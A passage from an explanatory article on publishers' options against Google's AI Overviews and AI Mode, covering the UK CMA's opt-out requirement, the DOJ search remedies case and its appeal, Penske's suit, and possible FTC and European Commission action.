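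These samples are small and unrepresentative, and they may overlap. They don't contradict Google, because its own figure allows for half of all sites doing no better in AI features. The comparison is also a poor measure of harm, because an overview can push an ordinary result down the page and reduce its clicks, which makes the links inside the overview look better.

The reports combine figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers asked for separate figures, but Google argued that people move between the two so often that a split would mislead, and the CMA did not require one. It did require Google to indicate which visits came from an AI feature. A publisher could then test Google's claim about "higher-quality clicks" by checking in its own records whether those visitors subscribe or buy more often than others.

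### Whether opting out brings readers back

A publisher can use the click reports to estimate fairly well what it would lose by opting out, but not what it would gain, because, as Wilson-Beales points out, the reports don't show how much traffic AI has displaced. The gain is probably small for a publisher that opts out alone.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made about 240 more clicks to outside websites per 1,000 searches that bring up an overview when a browser extension hid it. A publisher's opt-out doesn't hide the overview. Google can write it from other pages and still show it above the ordinary results, so few or none of those clicks return.

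The publisher also gives up its own link in the overview, though this may not cost much. Pew's researchers found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of results pages with an overview, or about 10 times in 1,000. Divided equally among eight cited pages, the median in Xu and colleagues' study, that is

10 / 8 = 1.25 clicks per page.

The figures come from different samples. Google has also added links to its overviews since Pew collected its data, so a cited page may get more clicks now. Even so, websites as a group lose far more clicks to the overviews than they gain from the links in them.

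If every publisher withdrew from Google's AI answers, Google would have little to base them on, and many of the lost clicks might return. But each publisher has a reason to stay whatever the others do. A publisher that leaves while its rivals remain loses a few clicks and recovers almost none, and one that stays when its rivals leave becomes one of the few sources Google can cite. Publishers could solve this by leaving together, but competition law may treat an agreement to do so as an illegal boycott.

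Refusing AI use makes more sense for a publisher whose material has no substitute, such as an original product test or a local investigation. Without that page, Google may have to give a weaker answer or none. This advantage can be brief, since another site may report the findings and remain available to Google. Google can easily replace a page that answers a common question, since it already cites many sites from outside the first page of ordinary results.

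The CMA addressed some of this problem by including foreign publishers, partly so that a site that opted out would not lose readers to rivals that could not. The site could still lose readers to rivals that chose to stay, and some respondents warned that AI Overviews were too prominent for publishers to leave in practice. In estimating the benefits, the CMA assumed there would be none in the first year.

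### Payment for staying in

The CMA expects the opt-out to work mainly through bargaining, because Google has more reason to pay for content that publishers can withhold. It will watch for deals between Google and publishers as a sign that this is happening, and has said it could bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Several respondents wanted the CMA to start on payment terms immediately because they doubted that an opt-out would give publishers enough leverage.

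Google's payment pilot is a step towards the market for content that Kint called for. It would compensate DCN's members only if the rate were high enough. The company in the earlier example would need $1.95 million a year from Google just to replace its lost advertising income. Paying for each contribution also rewards the publishers whose pages Google selects, who may not be the ones who lost the most readers.

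The pilot also makes opting out more expensive, because a site that withholds its pages contributes nothing to the answers and so earns nothing from the pilot. Some of Google's deals reportedly forbid opting out. A publisher that signs one gets a more certain income but can no longer threaten to opt out, which might have won it a better price next time. Large publishers with distinctive material can probably negotiate over that condition. A small site that Google can easily replace has much less to bargain with, and small sites seem to have lost the most search traffic, according to Chartbeat's figures.

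## DCN's arguments in the search remedies case and before regulators

In its search antitrust case, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google offer an opt-out, a proposal DCN had publicly welcomed. The judge refused because Google's violations in that case had little to do with publishers. Nine months later, Britain required Google to offer a similar opt-out.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default on their products, on terms that shut out rivals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the payments came to more than $26 billion a year and the agreements closed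 off roughly half the search market. Rivals therefore lacked the query and click data that a search engine needs to improve.

### What the Justice Department proposed

The Justice Department's first proposal, in November 2024, would have let publishers refuse to have their content indexed for search, used to train AI models or displayed as AI-generated content, according to The Current's *3 takeaways from the DOJ’s proposed remedies*.

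The detailed terms are in the revised proposed final judgment of 7 March 2025, which accompanies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). It would have required Google to give publishers "an easily useable mechanism to selectively opt-out" of search indexing and of training or fine-tuning, one model at a time. Publishers could also have opted out of AI products "on a product-by-product basis" without affecting their place in any other Google product. Google could not have retaliated against publishers that opted out, and it would have had to offer the same choice to people who post on its own sites, such as YouTube.

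This provision of the March text would have covered AI Overviews without naming them, because the text defined a generative AI product as anything that uses generative AI, including a single "feature" of a larger service. A newspaper could therefore have refused AI Overviews, accepted AI Mode and kept its ordinary listing. Google's 2026 opt-out is less flexible because one switch covers both.

A second provision would have barred Google from signing deals that stopped publishers from licensing their content to other search engines or AI developers. It would also have barred "most favoured nation" clauses, which oblige a publisher to give Google the best terms it offers anyone.

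The opt-out provision calls only for a mechanism and does not mention a crawler, although some press accounts describe it as a demand for a separate one. Digiday, for example, reported that the proposal "effectively separates Google's search crawler from its AI products", which is a fair description of the intended effect. Google could have complied with a setting that controlled how its systems used the pages Googlebot had already collected.

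### Why the government wanted publishers to have a choice

The government's reasons concerned Google's rivals more than publishers' income. The U.S. Department of Justice set them out in *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact*, filed on 29 May 2025, which lists facts the department wanted the judge to adopt.

The department argued that publishers don't want many companies' bots crawling their pages, but often let Google's in because they depend on its traffic. A company such as OpenAI can't offer them comparable traffic. Nick Turley of OpenAI had testified that Google could also pay publishers "a lot more money". The department added that Google's most-favoured-nation clauses had kept OpenAI from getting better terms and effectively pushed it out of many agreements.

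On this theory, an opt-out would help competition by making Google bargain for AI content separately from search. Publishers would benefit too, but their interests sometimes differ from those of Google's rivals. For instance, a publisher might welcome a large payment for an exclusive licence, but the government wanted to ban such licences because they deprive rivals of material.

The department called Google's existing controls "inadequate and coercive" and argued that better ones were feasible. It cited an internal Google document describing a setting that would limit a publisher's content to "traditional web + image results". It also said it was not asking Google to remove anything from existing models. Google's Liz Reid had testified that leaving a page out of a new model would be "fine", but her concession covered training, not grounding.

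### DCN's argument for remedies that reach AI

DCN supported the government from outside the courtroom. Jason Kint told The Current that the 2024 proposals would help "keep Google from exploiting its data dominance" in AI. After his Senate testimony in 2025, he urged the court in written answers, *Questions from Senator Cory A. Booker*, to impose "forward-looking remedies" on Google's AI products. He argued that the clicks and queries that had sustained Google's search monopoly would also give it an advantage in training AI, and that without such remedies it could repeat its anticompetitive conduct in the new market.

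Kint also told Booker that Google's dominance gives it significant influence over Americans' access to information. This argument about the health of democracy is harder to fit into an antitrust remedy than one about competition between search engines. Kint's answers did not mention an opt-out.

By August 2025 DCN was focusing on publishers' content and calling for an immediate injunction. DCN could not obtain one in the government's case because it was not a party. A private company or association that wants an antitrust injunction must bring its own suit and show that the conduct threatens to injure it.

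DCN's underlying complaint is that Google ties AI use to inclusion in search. Tying means making access to one product conditional on accepting another. Under US law, a tying claim generally requires two separate products, power in the market for the first, a condition that forces customers to take the second, and an effect on a substantial amount of business in the market for the second.

DCN could cite Judge Mehta's finding that Google is a monopolist as evidence of market power. Google's earlier publisher controls were good evidence that it attached a condition to appearing in search, since a publisher could refuse AI Overviews only by giving up its snippet or its listing. The government's evidence about OpenAI might help show an effect on other AI companies.

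The two-product requirement is more awkward for DCN because it also wants regulators to treat AI Overviews as part of Google's search monopoly. If AI Overviews are part of Search, Google has not tied two products together. DCN could answer that the two products are permission to index an article and permission to write an answer from it. But publishers supply those permissions to Google rather than buy them from it. Lawyers call it reciprocal dealing when one company will deal with another only if it gets something in return. DCN's argument may still describe an abuse of power, but it doesn't fit the usual form of a tying case.

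DCN does not appear to have filed anything in the remedies case. The News/Media Alliance, a separate association with more than 2,000 member publishers, filed a brief.

### Why Mehta refused

Mehta (2025) rejected the publisher opt-out in *United States v. Google LLC* on 2 September 2025. He wrote that it "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts" and would impose "overly regulatory requirements".

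The first reason is the purpose of an antitrust remedy. A court may use one to free a market from the illegal conduct, take away what the defendant gained from it and prevent the monopoly from recurring. Google broke the law through contracts that put its search engine in front of users. A rule against exclusive defaults addresses those contracts directly, but a rule about how Google uses a newspaper's articles does not.

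The government could reply that courts may go beyond banning the original conduct, and Mehta did so elsewhere in the ruling. He included generative AI in the remedies although the 2024 finding had not been about AI. He wanted to keep Google from extending its search dominance to chatbots, which had become a possible threat to search engines, so he barred exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app. He also required Google to provide search data and search results to qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

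Kint thus got much of what he had asked for in his answers to Booker, but in a form that did little for publishers. The remedies may even increase the number of companies that can answer questions without sending readers to publishers, since rivals can use Google's search results to improve their own AI products. More competition might give publishers more buyers for their content, but it won't necessarily restore their lost traffic.

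The evidence about publishers was also thin. In its list of witnesses cited from the remedies hearing, the U.S. Department of Justice named no one from a newspaper, magazine or broadcaster. The closest was an executive from Yahoo, which runs a search engine as well as news sites. To explain why publishers let Google crawl their pages, the department relied mainly on Turley and a computer scientist it had hired as an expert. Publishers themselves could have described what they would lose by refusing.

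In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025, Mehta repeated that "there can be no remedy absent a factual basis to support it". He was explaining his decisions on remedies generally, not the publisher opt-out in particular.

DCN published its traffic survey in August, after the hearing and less than three weeks before the ruling, which was too late to supply the missing evidence. The survey probably would not have changed the result, because a fall in search traffic is evidence that publishers were losing readers, and the government needed to show that an opt-out would restore competition between search engines.

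Mehta found that US Google searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews, which had "potentially strengthened" its position in search. This finding might have supported a stronger connection between Google's use of publishers' articles and its monopoly. If the articles make the overviews useful, Google's power to demand those articles could help preserve the monopoly. The government would still have had to show that letting publishers refuse would weaken Google's position, and the effect might be small if Google could easily replace their pages.

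### How DCN interpreted the ruling

Mehta expressed sympathy for publishers, writing that they were "caught between a rock and a hard place", as Digiday reported. The News/Media Alliance said it was disappointed and called the situation "a no-win scenario" for publishers.

DCN gave a more hopeful interpretation three months later, in a statement of 9 December 2025. It wrote that Mehta had acknowledged potential harms to publishers, particularly from AI training without freely given consent, and that these "may influence the shape of future remedies".

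The first part has some basis in Mehta's remark, but the second is hard to reconcile with his decision. He did not postpone the publisher opt-out or ask for more evidence, and his objection that the opt-out was unrelated to the violation would apply equally next year. He did say that he might revisit a ban on Google's payments for default placement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Mehta's sympathy might encourage a regulator or Congress to act, but it did not give publishers any rights in this case.

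### The final judgment and the appeal

Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, four days before DCN's statement. It lasts six years and sets up a technical committee to help with enforcement. Google keeps its Chrome browser and can still pay for default placement, but not for exclusivity.

In the opinion explaining the judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also narrowed the government's definition of a generative AI product, which could have covered AI functions in products unrelated to search. The court limited it to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. That definition also fairly describes AI Mode, but the judgment's AI provisions are meant to help Google's competitors and don't let publishers withhold articles.

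Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some remedies, which Mulholland (2026) announced for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notices of appeal on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

The remedies took effect the same day, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet have to share data because the technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that the two sides have also argued in the trial court about how far the ordered measures go.

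The federal government's appeal does not include the publisher opt-out. In its October 2026 brief, the U.S. Department of Justice objected to Mehta's remedies only on the ground that he had rejected a payment ban without deciding whether competition could recover without one. The states have concentrated on the same issue, according to MLex's *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough* (2026) and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

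Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google also challenges the data-sharing remedies and their extension to AI companies.

Publishers have more to lose from the appeal than to gain. If Google wins outright, DCN loses the finding of illegal monopoly that supports much of its argument. If the government wins a payment ban, other search engines may gain users over time, which would make publishers less dependent on Google. But an appeals court ordinarily decides only the issues the parties raise, so it is unlikely to order an opt-out.

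The Justice Department does not list DCN among the outside groups that filed briefs in the appeal. The list includes Microsoft, OpenAI, DuckDuckGo and Travel Lemming, a travel site whose founder, Nate Hake, had posted on X Google's slide about publisher controls. Both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the department filed its brief on 21 October.

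### Penske's private suit

A publisher can avoid the limits of the government's case by filing its own suit against Google. Penske Media did so, and Digital Content Next cited Penske's claim that Google illegally ties AI products to its search monopoly. In a private suit, a publisher can make Google's treatment of publishers the central issue without connecting it to Google's contracts with Apple or Samsung.

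The court dismissed the case in 2026 because there was no formal traffic agreement with Google. The lack of an agreement seriously weakens any claim that Google broke a bargain, but it less clearly weakens a claim of coercion. A monopolist can impose a condition without promising anything in return, and requiring publishers to let Google use their articles in AI answers or leave its index would be such a condition.

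The dismissal does not bind other trial courts or prevent regulators from pursuing similar theories. But because Google now offers an opt-out, a publisher would have more trouble persuading a judge that it needs an injunction. It could still seek damages for the period when it had no separate control.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power than the one the Justice Department used against Google. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that does not meet every requirement of a monopolisation case. The FTC could argue that Google used its control of search traffic to obtain articles for a product that competes with the articles' publishers. It would not have to show that this conduct resulted from Google's default-search contracts. Publishers cannot sue under Section 5, so they would have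 to persuade the FTC to act.

DCN has no known submission to the FTC on AI and search. The News/Media Alliance made submissions in May 2024 and May 2025.

The FTC has dealt with a similar complaint before. Rival websites accused Google of copying their content, such as user reviews, into its own specialised search services and threatening to remove the sites from search when they objected. The FTC closed its investigation in January 2013 after Google promised to let websites keep their content out of services such as its shopping and local results while staying in the general search results. The commitment was to last five years.

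That episode helps DCN in one respect, because it shows that a US agency has treated the choice between giving up content and leaving search as a competition problem, and that Google has agreed to separate the two. But the FTC obtained a voluntary commitment and never proved in court that the copying was illegal. The commitment also covered specialised services, not AI answers on the main results page. A similar commitment now would be useful to US publishers because Google has no obligation to keep offering them its AI opt-out.

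### The European investigation

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Digital Content Next supported the investigation the same day. It asked regulators to stop unauthorised use of publishers' content in AI products, make companies disclose how their models take in and display that content, and ensure publishers have control and fair compensation.

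European competition law suits this complaint better than the US search case did. It prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions, so the Commission can examine Google's terms for publishers directly. US monopolisation law mainly targets conduct that excludes competitors, and a monopolist does not usually break it just by demanding tough terms from suppliers. The Commission would still need to show that Google is dominant and that its terms are unfair.

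DCN's own evidence is more useful to the Commission than it was in Mehta's court, because the Commission's investigation covers the effect on publishers. But DCN's survey can't show how much traffic publishers lost to AI Overviews, and lost traffic alone would not make Google's terms unfair. The Commission would also have to consider what publishers could refuse and what they received in return. The worldwide opt-out has changed what publishers can refuse since DCN made its statement, but it has not settled what Google should pay for the content it uses.

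Britain's CMA did not have to prove that Google had broken the law before imposing its requirement, so it could order the kind of detailed publisher controls that Mehta considered too regulatory for a court. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, this was the first time a major regulator had forced Google to give publishers a formal say over how AI search features use their work.
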